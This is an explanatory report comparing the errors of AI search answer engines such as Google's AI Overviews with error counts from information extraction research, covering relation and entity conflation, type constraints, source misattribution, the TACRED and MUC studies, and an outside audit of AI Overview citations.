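# Errors in AI search answers compared with errors in information extraction

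## How extraction systems and answer engines turn text into statements

An answer engine is a search system in which a language model writes a short answer from retrieved web pages and cites them. The best-known example is AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with Google's ordinary search results. Google has said that more than a billion people use them. Answer engines repeatedly attach one person's facts to another, produce statements that could not be true of anything, and cite pages that do not support the claim.

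Engineers encountered similar errors earlier in information extraction, the automatic conversion of text into structured facts such as database entries. Researchers counted these errors and developed fixes for them. Whether those fixes help with answer engines depends partly on how similar the two kinds of system are. This sentence is enough to compare them: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris with her husband Pierre."

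### From a sentence to a database entry

An extraction system produces triples, which are facts written as subject, relation, object. *Information Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example (Golden Gate Park, location, San Francisco). The Curie sentence states (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), (Marie Curie, worked in, Paris) and (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre). On the natural reading, it also states (Pierre, worked in, Paris).

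First, a program called a named-entity tagger finds the names in the text, marking "Marie Curie" and "Pierre" as people and "Warsaw" and "Paris" as locations. Entity linking then matches each name to the real person, place or thing it refers to. "Pierre" has to be linked to the physicist Pierre Curie, not to another Pierre or the capital of South Dakota. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes this step in a Google system that extracted 1.6 billion distinct triples from over a billion web pages. The system had to match "Thomas Cruise Mapother IV", for instance, to the actor Tom Cruise's identifier in Freebase, a public database of facts.

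Next the system picks a relation from a fixed list (about 4,500 relations in Google's case), and finally it stores the triple with a note of the page it came from. The order varies, and some programs do two of these steps at once. *Neural relation extraction* (Aydar, Bozal and Ozbay, 2020) points out that when the steps run one after another, a later step cannot repair a mistake in an earlier one.

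Picking the relation is hard because most pairs of names in a sentence have no relation worth storing. The four names in the Curie sentence make six pairs, and a system has to accept Curie and Warsaw for "born in" but reject Curie and Paris. In TACRED, a collection of 106,264 examples that people labelled by hand for training extractors, about 80% carry the label "no relation". In a TACRED sentence with almost the same structure as the Curie one, Irene Morgan Kirkaldy was born in Baltimore and ran a child-care center in Queens with her second husband, Stanley. The correct city of birth is Baltimore, but an extractor could wrongly choose Queens.

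Labeling training data by hand is expensive, so many extractors learned from cheaper labels. Distant supervision provides such labels by assuming that any sentence naming two related entities states their relation. Mintz, Bills and colleagues used this method in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (2009). They took 102 relations from Freebase, searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both members of a known pair, and trained a classifier on the wording around the names. The assumption is often false. Freebase records that France contains Nantes, so a sentence about the Edict of Nantes helping the Protestants of France becomes a training example for "contains". In an example from Aydar and colleagues, a sentence about a mistake by Bill Gates that cost Microsoft $400 billion counts as evidence that he founded the company.

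The same thing can happen with birthplaces. Many people work in the city where they were born, so sentences like "X worked in Y" enter the training set as examples of "born in", and the classifier may come to treat "worked in" as weak evidence of birth. To reduce the effect of this noise, Mintz and colleagues pooled the evidence from every sentence that named the same two entities. Their system extracted 10,000 facts, 67.6% of which were correct.

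### Four ways to get Marie Curie wrong

Some of the patterns in these systems were very loose. Dong's talk *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2014), which shares its title with the paper, shows one that matches any X followed by "born" and then Y, and stores Y as X's date of birth. If that pattern were adapted to birthplaces and run on the Curie sentence, Warsaw, Paris and Pierre would all be candidates, because all three come after "born".

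(Curie, born in, Paris) is a *relation conflation*, a statement whose parts appear in the sources but are joined by the wrong relation or with the wrong participants. Curie, Paris and a birth all appear in the sentence, but it doesn't give Paris as Curie's birthplace.

(Curie, born in, Pierre) is a *type violation*, because people are not born in other people. The rule it breaks is a type constraint, a rule on what kinds of thing a relation may join. Each relation r has a domain, the set of types its subject may have, and a range, the set of types its object may have. The constraint is then:

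accept (s, r, o) only if type(s) ∈ domain(r) and type(o) ∈ range(r)

For "born in", the domain is {person} and the range is {place}. Lists of relations often include such pairings. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, show "founder" joining a person to an organisation and "family" joining two people. An entity in Freebase can have several types, so the sensible reading is that at least one of them must match the relation's domain or range.

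A triple can pass the type check and still be false, as (Curie, born in, Paris) does. The check also depends on the types it receives. If the linking step has mistaken "Pierre" for the city in South Dakota, (Curie, born in, Pierre) passes too. Wrong types can also lead the check to reject correct facts. One of the patterns that the classifier of Mintz and colleagues weighted heavily for place of birth was "[person] is the birthplace of [person]", presumably because the tagger had labelled some towns as people. A strict check on those labels would have thrown away correct birthplaces. Extraction researchers ran trials to find out how much type checks catch in practice.

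The third error is *entity conflation*, treating two different people, organisations or things as one. If the web also holds a page about a present-day nurse called Marie Curie, who was born in Paris, the extractor may read the relation correctly but link the name to the physicist. The result is (Marie Curie, born in, Paris), the same false triple that the misread sentence gave, so nobody can tell the two errors apart without going back to the source page. In a real case from Dong and colleagues, the system mistook the Broadway show *Les Misérables* for the novel.

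The fourth error, *source misattribution*, is citing a source that does not contain the statement it is cited for, or crediting a statement to the wrong source. This can happen even when the statement is true. For example, a system might correctly give Curie's birthplace as Warsaw but link to a page about her Paris laboratory that never mentions where she was born.

Like answer engines that cite sources, extraction systems could credit a true statement to a text that doesn't state it. Pierre Curie was born in Paris, but an extractor that drew (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) from the example sentence would have credited that fact to a sentence that doesn't state it. Dong's talk includes a real example. Google's system had extracted (Obama, nationality, USA) 2,481 times, and a slide shows one of those extractions, from a Telegraph blog post, as wrong. The system gave the triple a probability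 of 1 but gave that extraction from the blog post a probability of 0.261.

These categories overlap. The triple (Curie, born in, Pierre) is both a type violation and a relation conflation, since every part of it is in the sentence. Only fabrication, which is false content that no retrieved source contains, is by definition separate from relation conflation. "Born in Vienna" would be a fabrication if no retrieved page mentioned Vienna.

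### From a question to a cited answer

To answer a question such as "Where was Marie Curie born?", an answer engine uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reduces RAG to three steps: the system retrieves the most relevant passages, builds a prompt from them and the question, and calls the model to write an answer using that prompt. Working systems have more parts, and each can go wrong.

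Before it receives any questions, the system splits its documents into passages, or "chunks". In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of a kind common in industry and found that splitting alone can cause errors. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, their system missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country". A system could miss Curie's birthplace in the same way if a chunk of her biography begins "She was born in Warsaw".

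The next step is retrieval. In a common design, a model turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, ahead of time. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors. This is fast because each passage needs processing only once, but it doesn't compare the question with the passages word by word. A slower model, called a reranker, does that for the top-scoring passages, and only the best of them go on to the next step.

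In a guide for website owners, Google describes a further step called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related searches from the user's query. For example, a question about a weedy lawn also triggers a search for the best herbicides. The extra searches should find useful pages that the original wording would have missed. But they presumably also give the model more people and cities to tell apart at once, including some that share a name.

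Then the model writes. It produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | R(q), instructions, q, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where q is the question, R(q) the retrieved passages, and x₁ to xₙ the tokens of the answer. Each token depends on the passages, the instructions, the question and whatever the model has written so far. Nothing in the formula corresponds to a subject, a relation or an object. With the Curie sentence in the prompt, both Warsaw and Paris are available to follow "born in", and what separates them is that the model gives one a much higher probability than the other. A model that gets this right nearly every time is still not applying a rule, and there is no point in the process where the type constraint above would naturally slot in.

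In the simplest arrangement, the model generates citations along with the prose. Jurafsky and Martin quote a prompt that tells the model to use only the search results and to "always cite for any factual claim". If the model learned Curie's birthplace in training, but the prompt contains only the page about her laboratory, the instruction to cite everything may lead it to cite that page for "Warsaw". Google wrote in a May 2024 post that AI Overviews are built to show only information that top web results support. Outside audits have tried to measure how often answer engines achieve this.

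### Where the two kinds of system differ

An extraction system with a fixed list of relations can look up the domain and range of "born in", which are the types of subject and object it allows. An answer engine may write that Paris was the making of Marie Curie, a relation that no list includes. Checking that sentence against type constraints first requires turning it back into triples, which is itself information extraction and has its own errors. Open information extraction falls between the two. It records each relation as a string of words from the text, such as "has a hub in", and leaves matching those strings to a standard list for a later step.

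The second difference is that an extraction system stores its mistakes in one place. A false triple stays in the database until someone removes it, but engineers can gather every page that seemed to state it and weigh the evidence. Dong and colleagues did this for their 1.6 billion triples, computing a probability for each from the pages and extractors behind it. Of the triples that scored above 0.9, 94% were right. An answer engine writes each answer for one user. It could compare sources before writing, but there is no stored row to correct afterwards, and the next person to ask may get different wording or a different error.

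Training knowledge is probably the deepest difference. Some extractors are designed not to use any knowledge about the people in a sentence. In a design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the system replaces names with their types before classifying, so the input shows only that some person was born in some location, and anything the model learned about Curie in training can't affect the result. A large language model has facts about her stored in its parameters. These can help, for example when a passage has lost her name, but they can also lead the model to answer from memory when the passages don't contain the answer, an error that Leung and colleagues call parametric overreliance. An extraction classifier can wrongly join two names from the text it is given, while a language model can also add a name that the text doesn't contain.

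The two kinds of system can be connected. According to Google, the model behind AI Overviews works with the Knowledge Graph, the company's database of entities and facts, so a wrong triple in that database could in principle end up in a generated answer.

### Symptom, cause and stage

Suppose an answer engine replies that Marie Curie was born in Paris. The wrong birthplace is the symptom visible in the output, and it could have quite different causes.

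| What happened | Cause | Stage at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The page itself gives Paris as the birthplace | Source error | None inside the system |
| The splitter separated "She was born in Warsaw" from Curie's name, the search missed it, and the model guessed | Lost context | Chunking |
| The search found the Warsaw passage, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the model | Poor ranking | Reranking |
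| A page about the nurse reached the model, which merged the two women | Shared name | Retrieval or generation, depending on the rule |
| The Warsaw sentence reached the model, which joined "born in" to the wrong city | Misreading | Generation |

The first row is a source error, where the page itself is wrong. An extraction error occurs when the page is right but the system misreads it. Dong's talk illustrates the difference with three wrong answers for Obama's nationality. "Chicago" was an extraction error, "North America" came from linking a phrase to the wrong entity, and "Kenya" was a source error, because the web pages themselves stated it. A type check requiring nationality to be a country would reject the first two answers but accept "Kenya".

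Google's 2024 post also sorts errors by cause, attributing them to misread queries, misread nuances of language and a shortage of good pages. Its best-known example is the search "How many rocks should I eat?", where the overview drew on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. Google says the overview linked to that page faithfully, so the answer would count as an error in a tally of bad advice but not in a tally of bad citations.

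Errors are hard to count by stage because one wrong statement can have several faults. When Dong and colleagues examined 25 false triples, they found 11 errors in identifying the triple, 11 in entity linking, 5 in picking the relation and 1 in the source. Because this makes 28 errors in 25 triples, the published percentages add up to 112. Leung and colleagues avoided the overlap by having annotators record only the earliest stage that went wrong, reasoning that early errors cause later ones. Their automatic classifier starts with the last stage instead. It assigns the error to generation if enough of the right material had reached the model, and otherwise works backwards through the earlier stages.

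The human annotators and the classifier agreed on 57.8% of the 377 errors. The annotators attributed 161 errors to retrieval and 93 to generation, while the classifier attributed 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation. An engineer relying on the annotators' counts would fix the search, but one relying on the classifier's counts would have little reason to prioritize it over generation.

Sorting errors by symptom, cause or stage also requires different information. A reader can identify a type violation from the statement alone, but needs the cited page as well to identify source misattribution. Telling relation conflation from entity conflation requires the pages the system actually used, and assigning an error to a stage requires the system's internal records of what it split, ranked and dropped. Someone testing a commercial answer engine from outside can therefore count symptoms and sometimes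 infer a cause, but cannot determine the stage.

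## Hand-counted errors in information extraction

Researchers who built extraction systems had the source texts, and often the internal records, so they could compare a wrong triple with its source sentence and work out what had gone wrong. Between the early 1990s and 2020, several groups did this by hand for samples of 20 to about 1,000 errors.

### Scoring against an answer key

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) were competitions in which systems read articles and filled in forms. In one task at the fifth conference, in 1993, the forms described joint ventures, with slots for such things as each company's name, location and nationality. Human readers filled in the same forms to make an answer key. Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, describe how a program then compared the two, slot by slot. If one slot of a form asked for Marie Curie's birthplace and another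 for her place of death, and the article gave only the birthplace, the categories would work like this:

| Category | Slot | Answer key | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Birthplace | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Partial | Birthplace | Warsaw | A near match, such as "Warsaw area" |
| Incorrect | Birthplace | Warsaw | Paris |
| Missing | Birthplace | Warsaw | Blank |
| Spurious | Place of death | Blank | Paris |

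The official score was an error rate, in which a partial match counted as half an error:

error = (incorrect + ½ partial + missing + spurious) / (correct + partial + incorrect + missing + spurious)

A sample report for the joint-venture task lists 6,793 correct answers, 149 partial, 1,562 incorrect, 3,621 missing and 5,405 spurious. If each partial answer counts as half an error, that makes 10,662.5 errors out of 17,530, or 61%. Incorrect answers were a fairly small part of the total. Missing answers, where the system left a slot blank that it should have filled, were more than twice as common, and spurious answers, where it filled a slot that should have stayed blank, were more than three times as common.

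Each form grouped its slots into objects, such as one company, and the scoring program first matched the system's objects to those in the key. About 70% of the spurious answers were in unmatched objects. When the program counted only the matched objects, the spurious answers fell from 5,405 to 1,624. Some of the unmatched objects may have been real companies that the system described too badly for the program to match. Each such company would have produced a block of spurious answers and another of missing ones.

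A spurious answer can come straight from the article, so "spurious" doesn't mean fabricated. "Paris" is in the Curie sentence, but not as the place where she died. The categories also don't distinguish answers of the wrong type from other errors. "Paris" and "Pierre" would both count as incorrect birthplaces, although "Paris" is a plausible mistake and "Pierre" is an absurd one.

Chinchor and Sundheim also decided not to score slots that both the answer key and the system left blank, because otherwise a poor system could do well by hardly answering. Counting those blanks as correct would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on one test set from the previous conference. Anyone scoring an answer engine faces the same decision about questions it declines to answer.

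### Answers that every system missed

A later competition, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was closer to what an answer engine does. In its slot-filling task, a system received the name of a person or organisation and had to search 1.7 million news articles and web posts for facts to fill as many as 42 slots, such as spouse, employer and city of birth. The best systems rarely scored above 30% on the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers it finds).

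In *Challenges in the Knowledge Base Population Slot Filling Task* (2012), Min and Grishman collected 140 answers that human annotators had found but every system in the 2010 evaluation had missed. They read the article each answer came from and judged what had probably caused the systems to miss it.

The most common obstacle was inference. For example, one answer was that a tree farm in North Carolina was a member of the National Christmas Tree Association, but no sentence stated this. A reader had to infer it from the facts that the farm had won the national contest, that the association's members compete to take part in the contest, and that a winner must have taken part.

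Coreference errors, which are failures to work out that two expressions refer to the same thing, came next with 30 cases. In 19 of them, the article had replaced a name with a description, such as "the operation" for a business named earlier. A RAG system can fail in the same way. Leung and colleagues' system missed a passage that called the Philippines "the country".

Only about 10% of the failures involved a relation stated within one sentence, although researchers had studied that problem most. Around 39% of the answers had two causes of failure, and another 13% had three.

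In about 6% of cases, the "missed" answer was a mistake by the human annotators. In one case, they conflated two relations, accepting 2003 as the year Ownit Mortgage Solutions was founded when the article said only that the founder and his partners had bought a small mortgage company that year. In a further 10%, the guidelines were unclear, for example on whether a state representative counts as a "top member" of the House.

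In *Analysing recall loss in named entity slot filling*, Pink, Nothman and Curran (2014) objected that this method could only suggest likely causes, because someone reading the article can't tell whether the right answer was never among a system's candidates or was discarded later. They took 535 correct answers, all names, and ran the documents containing them through increasingly strict filters. After each filter, they recorded how many correct answers remained and how many candidates a later stage would have to sort through.

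| What the filter keeps | Correct answers left | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Any run of words inside a noun phrase | 97% | 53,966,773 |
| Recognised names | 90% | 562,318 |
| Names of the right type for the slot | 88% | 109,241 |
| Those sharing a sentence with any mention of the person or organisation, including "she" or "the company" | 80% | 49,170 |
| Those sharing a sentence with the actual name | 64% | 18,331 |

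The test measured how well types narrow a search. The type filter removed 81% of the candidates and lowered recall by two percentage points. Every correct answer it removed had received the wrong type from the name tagger. The filter left 109,241 candidates for 535 answers, so nearly all the remaining candidates were still wrong.

The fourth filter lost 44 more answers. Pink and colleagues attributed 28 of these to failed coreference and only 7 to a missing inference about someone's job or location, the reverse of Min and Grishman's ranking. The difference probably comes from the samples. If a fact appears in several articles, at least one system is likely to find a sentence that states it with both names, so a coreference problem elsewhere doesn't matter. Min and Grishman looked only at answers that every system had missed, which would include more that no sentence stated outright.

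Both studies dealt with answers that systems failed to give. Neither counted the false ones.

### Garbled relations and lost attributions

Researchers have counted false output in open information extraction, where the system copies the relation's wording from the text instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *Identifying Relations for Open Information Extraction*, Fader, Soderland and Etzioni (2011) ran several systems on 500 sentences from the web and had two judges mark each extraction as correct or incorrect. The paper also describes two faults common in earlier systems.

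An incoherent extraction has a relation phrase that means nothing. For example, from a sentence reporting that Extendicare had agreed to buy Arbor Health Care for $432 million "in cash and assumed debt", the extraction system TextRunner produced (Arbor Health Care, for assumed, debt). Such extractions made up about 13% of TextRunner's output, and 15% and 30% of the output of two versions of another system, WOE. Fader and colleagues blamed the systems' method of classifying each word separately as part of the relation or not, which gave longer phrases more chances for error.

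An uninformative extraction leaves out essential information. For example, from "Faust made a deal with the devil", earlier systems produced (Faust, made, a deal), which omits whom the deal was with. Uninformative extractions were rarer, at roughly 4% to 7% of these systems' output.

A modern language model is unlikely to write "for assumed". But the Arbor triple also wrongly attaches the debt to the company being bought, when it was part of the buyer's payment. A language model could make that mistake in fluent English, which would make it harder for a reader to notice.

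Fader and colleagues built ReVerb around two rules for relation phrases. First, a phrase had to be an unbroken run of words that started with a verb and, if it was longer than the verb, ended in a preposition or similar word. Second, it had to occur with at least 20 different pairs of participants in 500 million web sentences, which excluded phrases so specific that they fitted only one case. The second rule reduced these overspecific phrases from 20% of the output to 1%. Uninformative extractions also fell to 1%.

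The remaining errors are more relevant to answer engines. In 65% of ReVerb's incorrect extractions, the relation phrase was right but the participants were wrong. ReVerb took the nearest suitable noun phrase on each side of the relation, which is often not the correct participant. Most of these errors would be called relation conflations in this report. Another 16% came from relations with more than two participants. For example, ReVerb extracted (I, gave, him) from "I gave him 15 photographs".

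The judges agreed on 86% of the extractions, which gives a kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges marking at random, but with the same overall share of "correct" verdicts, would have agreed about 56% of the time here. The published results cover only the extractions the judges agreed on, so they leave out the debatable ones, where a relation or participant may have been only slightly wrong.

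ReVerb could also get every word right and still store a false statement. *Open Language Learning for Information Extraction* (Mausam, Schmitz and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "Early astronomers believed that the earth is the center of the universe", from which ReVerb extracted (the earth, be the center of, the universe). From "If he wins five key states, Romney will be elected President", it extracted that Romney will be elected President.

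The astronomers' triple has the right participants and the relation given in the text, but it omits that somebody else held this view. This is an early case of lost attribution. A reader who looked up the source page would find the triple's exact words there.

Mausam and colleagues built a successor, OLLIE, that analyzes the grammar around each triple. If the triple is in a clause governed by a verb such as "believe", OLLIE adds a field recording who believed it. If the triple depends on a condition, OLLIE records that too. It can give a low confidence score to triples it can't repair this way.

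The older systems lost attributions partly because a triple has no place for them. An answer engine writes prose and could easily keep the words "early astronomers believed", so if it drops them, there must be another cause.

### Wrong participants and wrong labels

The most detailed error table comes from TACRED, a collection hand-labelled by crowd workers. By 2020 the best systems had reached an F-measure of about 71% on it. *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) examines how much of the remaining error came from the systems and how much from the labels.

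"TACRED Revisited" ran 49 extraction models on the TACRED test set and selected the 1,923 examples that at least half of the models got wrong, plus 427 easy ones for comparison. Trained linguists then relabelled them all, changing the label on 49.9% of the hard examples and 8.9% of the easy ones. In one typical mistake, crowd workers had recorded Havana as Alan Gross's city of residence because police arrested him at the airport there. On the corrected test set, the same models' average F-measure rose from 62.1% to 70.1%.

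After the correction, the answer that most models chose was still wrong in 1,017 cases. Two annotators sorted these by cause, and a third settled disagreements.

| Type of error | What happened | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | The models found no relation although the sentence stated one | 646 | 63.5% |
| Wrong arguments | The relation was in the sentence but belonged to someone or something else | 109 | 10.7% |
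| Relation definition | The models made a sensible inference that the guidelines forbid | 96 | 9.4% |
| Context ignored | The answer fitted the entity types but nothing else in the sentence | 52 | 5.1% |
| Linguistic distractor | Words suggesting the relation had no proper connection to either entity | 35 | 3.4% |
| Entity type | An entity had the wrong type | 31 | 3.0% |
| Inverted arguments | The models swapped subject and object | 25 | 2.5% |
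| Span | A name had the wrong boundaries | 12 | 1.2% |
| Factuality | The models missed a negation, hope or speculation | 11 | 1.1% |
| Total | | 1,017 | |

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, but this fell to 0.67 without the "no relation" category. That category takes little judgement because it only requires checking whether the model answered "no relation". The annotators found it harder to agree on why a model had picked a wrong relation, so the smaller rows are less certain than the overall kappa suggests.

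In the other 371 cases the models' output was false, or at least not allowed by the guidelines. Wrong and inverted arguments account for 134 of these, or 36%. For example, one sentence identifies Dayana Rodrigues as the wife of a man named Bruno and also mentions someone called Samudio, and the models extracted a marriage between Rodrigues and Samudio. The same kind of relation conflation occurs in answer engines. A crude rule for choosing participants could explain such errors in ReVerb, but these models had learned the task from tens of thousands of labelled examples.

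The factuality row includes an error in which the models recorded a man as an astronaut when he only hoped to become one. This resembles the error involving the astronomers' belief about the earth. The models made only 11 factuality errors, but Alt and colleagues suspect that TACRED contains too few sentences of this sort to test properly whether models can handle them.

Of the 31 entity-type errors, 30 came from wrong labels in the dataset. For example, a sentence in TACRED describes Christopher Bollyn as "an independent journalist", but "independent" is labelled as a religion, and the models gave it as his religion. A type check would have missed this error, because the relation requires a religion and "independent" was labelled as one.

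This doesn't mean that extractors hardly ever violate type constraints. TACRED gives a type for every entity, and its crowd workers could choose only relations that fit the types of the two entities, so the labels contained almost no type violations. Models trained on those labels learned to rely on types, sometimes too much. Given "Bibi, a mother of five", they gave Bibi's age as five, because an age is a number and so is five. That error is in the "context ignored" row, where a type check would catch nothing because the types match by definition.

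### Twenty-five false triples at Google

TACRED supplies both entities, so a model can't fail by confusing one real person with another. Google's extraction system had to identify entities itself, and this was one of its two biggest problems. Dong and colleagues found the following 28 errors in a random sample of 25 false triples. The 95% intervals are calculated from their counts.

| Error | Triples | Share | 95% interval | Example |
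|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the triple | 11 | 44% | 27% to 63% | Part of an album's name became the artist |
| Linking the entity | 11 | 44% | 27% to 63% | The musical *Les Misérables* became the novel |
| Picking the relation | 5 | 20% | 9% to 39% | A book's author became its editor |
| Source | 1 | 4% | 1% to 20% | |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some triples count in more than one row. But at least 22 of the triples had only one error, so the overlap is much smaller than in Min and Grishman's sample.

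The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small samples. For a share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.44 and n = 25, this gives 0.27 and 0.63, so entity linking could have caused anywhere from a little over a quarter to well over half of all of Google's false triples. We can't tell from this sample whether it was a bigger problem than picking the relation, since the two intervals overlap. The result for sources is more useful despite the tiny count, because even at the top of its range, only about a fifth of the false triples would have come from pages that were themselves wrong.

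Dong and colleagues also checked 20 triples that their system had given a probability of 1 but that Freebase appeared to contradict. Eight were extraction errors: three in identifying the triple, three in entity linking and two in picking the relation. Ten weren't errors. In five of those, Freebase had an incomplete list of values, and in the other five the extracted value was correct but more specific or more general than the one in Freebase, such as New York City where Freebase had the USA. Of the remaining two, one was a mistake in Freebase and one was too hard to judge. An automatic comparison with Freebase would have counted all 20 as errors.

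In all eight real errors, one or two extraction programs had made the same mistake on many web pages, and the system had treated the repetition as confirmation. Dong and colleagues counted each combination of a page and a program as one piece of support, and found that triples with 1,000 pieces were right only about 75% of the time. For a given amount of support, triples that at least eight different programs had extracted were on average 70% more accurate than those from a single program.

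An answer engine normally has one model read all the retrieved pages. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of sentence, a fact it finds on five pages may be the same mistake made five times.

A false triple can also have more than one cause. In *Knowledge Fusion and Knowledge-Based Trust*, a later talk about rating websites by the accuracy of their facts, Dong returns to Barack Obama's nationality, which Google's programs had extracted as "Kenya" 2,087 times. Some pages did make that claim, including one about a court case over his eligibility for office. But another extraction came from a Ugandan newspaper report in which Obama said the United States would respect the winner of Kenya's election. The triple was a source error on the first page and a relation conflation on the second, so a tally that gives each false triple a single cause would misdescribe one of them.

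### Noisy training labels and semantic drift

The programs that Google used on ordinary text were trained by distant supervision, which labels training examples automatically. Alt and colleagues report that Riedel, Yao and McCallum checked such labels on news text in 2010 and found about 31% of them wrong. The check covered 100 examples for each of three relations: nationality, place of birth and one place containing another.

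Alt and colleagues point out that this is lower than the share of wrong labels they found in TACRED, which people labelled. The comparison is unfair to the human labellers because Riedel's team sampled at random, while the figure of about 50% for TACRED comes from examples chosen because most models had failed on them. When TACRED's creators checked 300 random examples, 93.3% were labelled correctly.

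Requiring more words to match still leaves many errors. To train OLLIE, Mausam and colleagues searched the web for sentences that contained both participants of a known triple and the main word of the relation. For (Boyle, is born in, Ireland), the search could return a sentence about a Felix G. Wharton, born in the part of Ireland where "the Boyles did their schooling". That sentence contains all the words, but the person born in Ireland is Wharton. In a hand check of 100 sentences, only 64 expressed the intended triple.

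A further rule, that the words had to be close together in the sentence's grammatical structure, raised this to 90 and shrank the training set from 18 million sentences to 4 million. Grammatical structure is evidently a better guide to who did what than the mere presence of the right words, but one sentence in ten was still a wrong training example.

In these cases the noise enters once, before the system starts running. Semantic drift occurs when a system learns from its own output, so its mistakes become training data for more mistakes. Suppose a system starts with a dozen cities and looks for phrases that often occur with them. It learns "flights to X", which fits cities well but also adds Jamaica and Hawaii to the list. With those on the list, it learns "the beaches of X" and "the island of X", and soon it is collecting islands, even though each step looks reasonable given the list at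 that point.

NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner) was a Carnegie Mellon University system built to run in this way indefinitely. It started with a set of categories and relations and a few examples of each, then read the web, added high-confidence beliefs and learned from them. Rules limited drift, for example by barring anything from belonging to two incompatible categories. In its first 67 days, NELL stored about 242,000 beliefs, and human judges estimated that 74% were correct. Accuracy fell from 90% for beliefs added in the first third of the run to 57% for those added in the last third. Drift is the obvious explanation, though a system like this probably also finds the easy facts first.

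An answer engine that doesn't learn from its answers can't drift this way by itself. Something similar could still happen if websites publish its mistakes and it later retrieves those pages as sources.

### Shares, rates and causes

Hand counts are good for establishing what kinds of error occur and roughly which are common in a given sample. The shares from different studies aren't directly comparable, though, because systems perform different steps and can only make errors in the steps they perform. Entity linking causes 44% of Google's false triples but doesn't appear in the TACRED table, because the TACRED task doesn't include identifying which real person a name refers to. ReVerb has no category for type violations because its relations are strings of words with no domain or range to violate.

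The shares aren't error rates either. For 43% of the examples that Alt and colleagues had selected, most of the 49 models' answers were wrong, but the selection favoured hard examples. On the full corrected test set, four other models had error rates between 7.9% and 11.9%. Google's 25 triples were a random sample of false ones, so they can't be used to estimate how many triples were false. Dong and colleagues estimated separately, by comparing triples with Freebase, that about 30% were correct.

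Causes are even harder to identify, because someone who reads only errors never sees how often the suspected cause was present and did no harm. For example, the obvious explanation for the 109 wrong-argument errors in TACRED is that the sentence mentions another person, but that evidently isn't enough to cause an error, even if every such error needs one. Alt and colleagues checked every sentence in the test set that contained an extra entity of the same type as one of the two in question, and found that the models' error rates on those sentences were close to their overall rates.

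Alt and colleagues also altered sentences to see what the models relied on. One of the models, SpanBERT, was given placeholders instead of the two names, while another, KnowBERT, was given the names and had learned about entities from Wikipedia. On intact sentences, both scored about 89% on the F-measure for relations between two people or two organisations. When the researchers deleted everything except the two names and the words between them, SpanBERT fell to 58.2% and KnowBERT only to 83.8%. KnowBERT seems to have got many of its answers from the names.

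## Outside audits of AI search answers

Auditors outside the company that runs an answer engine can see only the questions, answers and links that any user can see. They usually submit many questions, download the cited pages and check the answers against them. Nelson Liu and two colleagues did this for early answer engines in 2023. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they were attached to, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

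### Five labels for 98,020 claims

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) carried out a much larger audit in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they collected the searches trending in the United States each day and submitted them to Google, 55,393 times in all. Google showed an AI Overview 7,583 times (13.7%). The auditors saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited, typically about eight.

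A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each overview into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately. An overview about the 2026 NFL Draft became 13 claims, including that Round 1 would start at 8 p.m. on April 23 and that ABC would broadcast the draft. The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

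| Label | What the cited pages do | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | State the claim directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support it in broader or less precise terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Disagree with each other about it | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Contradict it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Don't mention it | 6,840 | 7.0% |

"Omitted" means that no cited source mentions the claim, not that the overview left it out. Xu and colleagues count clear and vague claims as supported and the other 11.0% as unsupported.

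The model checked each claim against all the cited pages together, so a claim passed even if it linked to the wrong cited page. The 11.0% therefore does not count these misattributions.

Of the overviews, 41.9% contained no unsupported claims. If unsupported claims fell at random, an overview with 13 claims, about the average, would have a 22% chance of containing none (0.89¹³). Some of the difference comes from short overviews, but unsupported claims probably also cluster in particular overviews. In 64 overviews, the cited pages supported none of the claims.

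### How reliable the 11.0% is

Two annotators checked the splitting step on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts, so it captured about 83% of the facts in the overviews. For example, the NFL overview lists ESPN first among the broadcasters, but the fact that ESPN will show the draft is missing from all 13 claims. These omissions matter if the model tends to skip complicated sentences, where relations are more likely to be wrong.

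To check the labelling step, the annotators reviewed 20 verdicts for each label and agreed with 98 of the 100. They found the other two, one clear verdict and one vague verdict, too generous. One error in 20 is weak evidence about the clear label, which covers 85% of all claims. By Wilson's formula, the true error rate for clear verdicts could be anywhere between 1% and 24%. If 5% of the clear claims had no support, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11.0%. If those claims were only vague, the unsupported share would stay at 11.0%.

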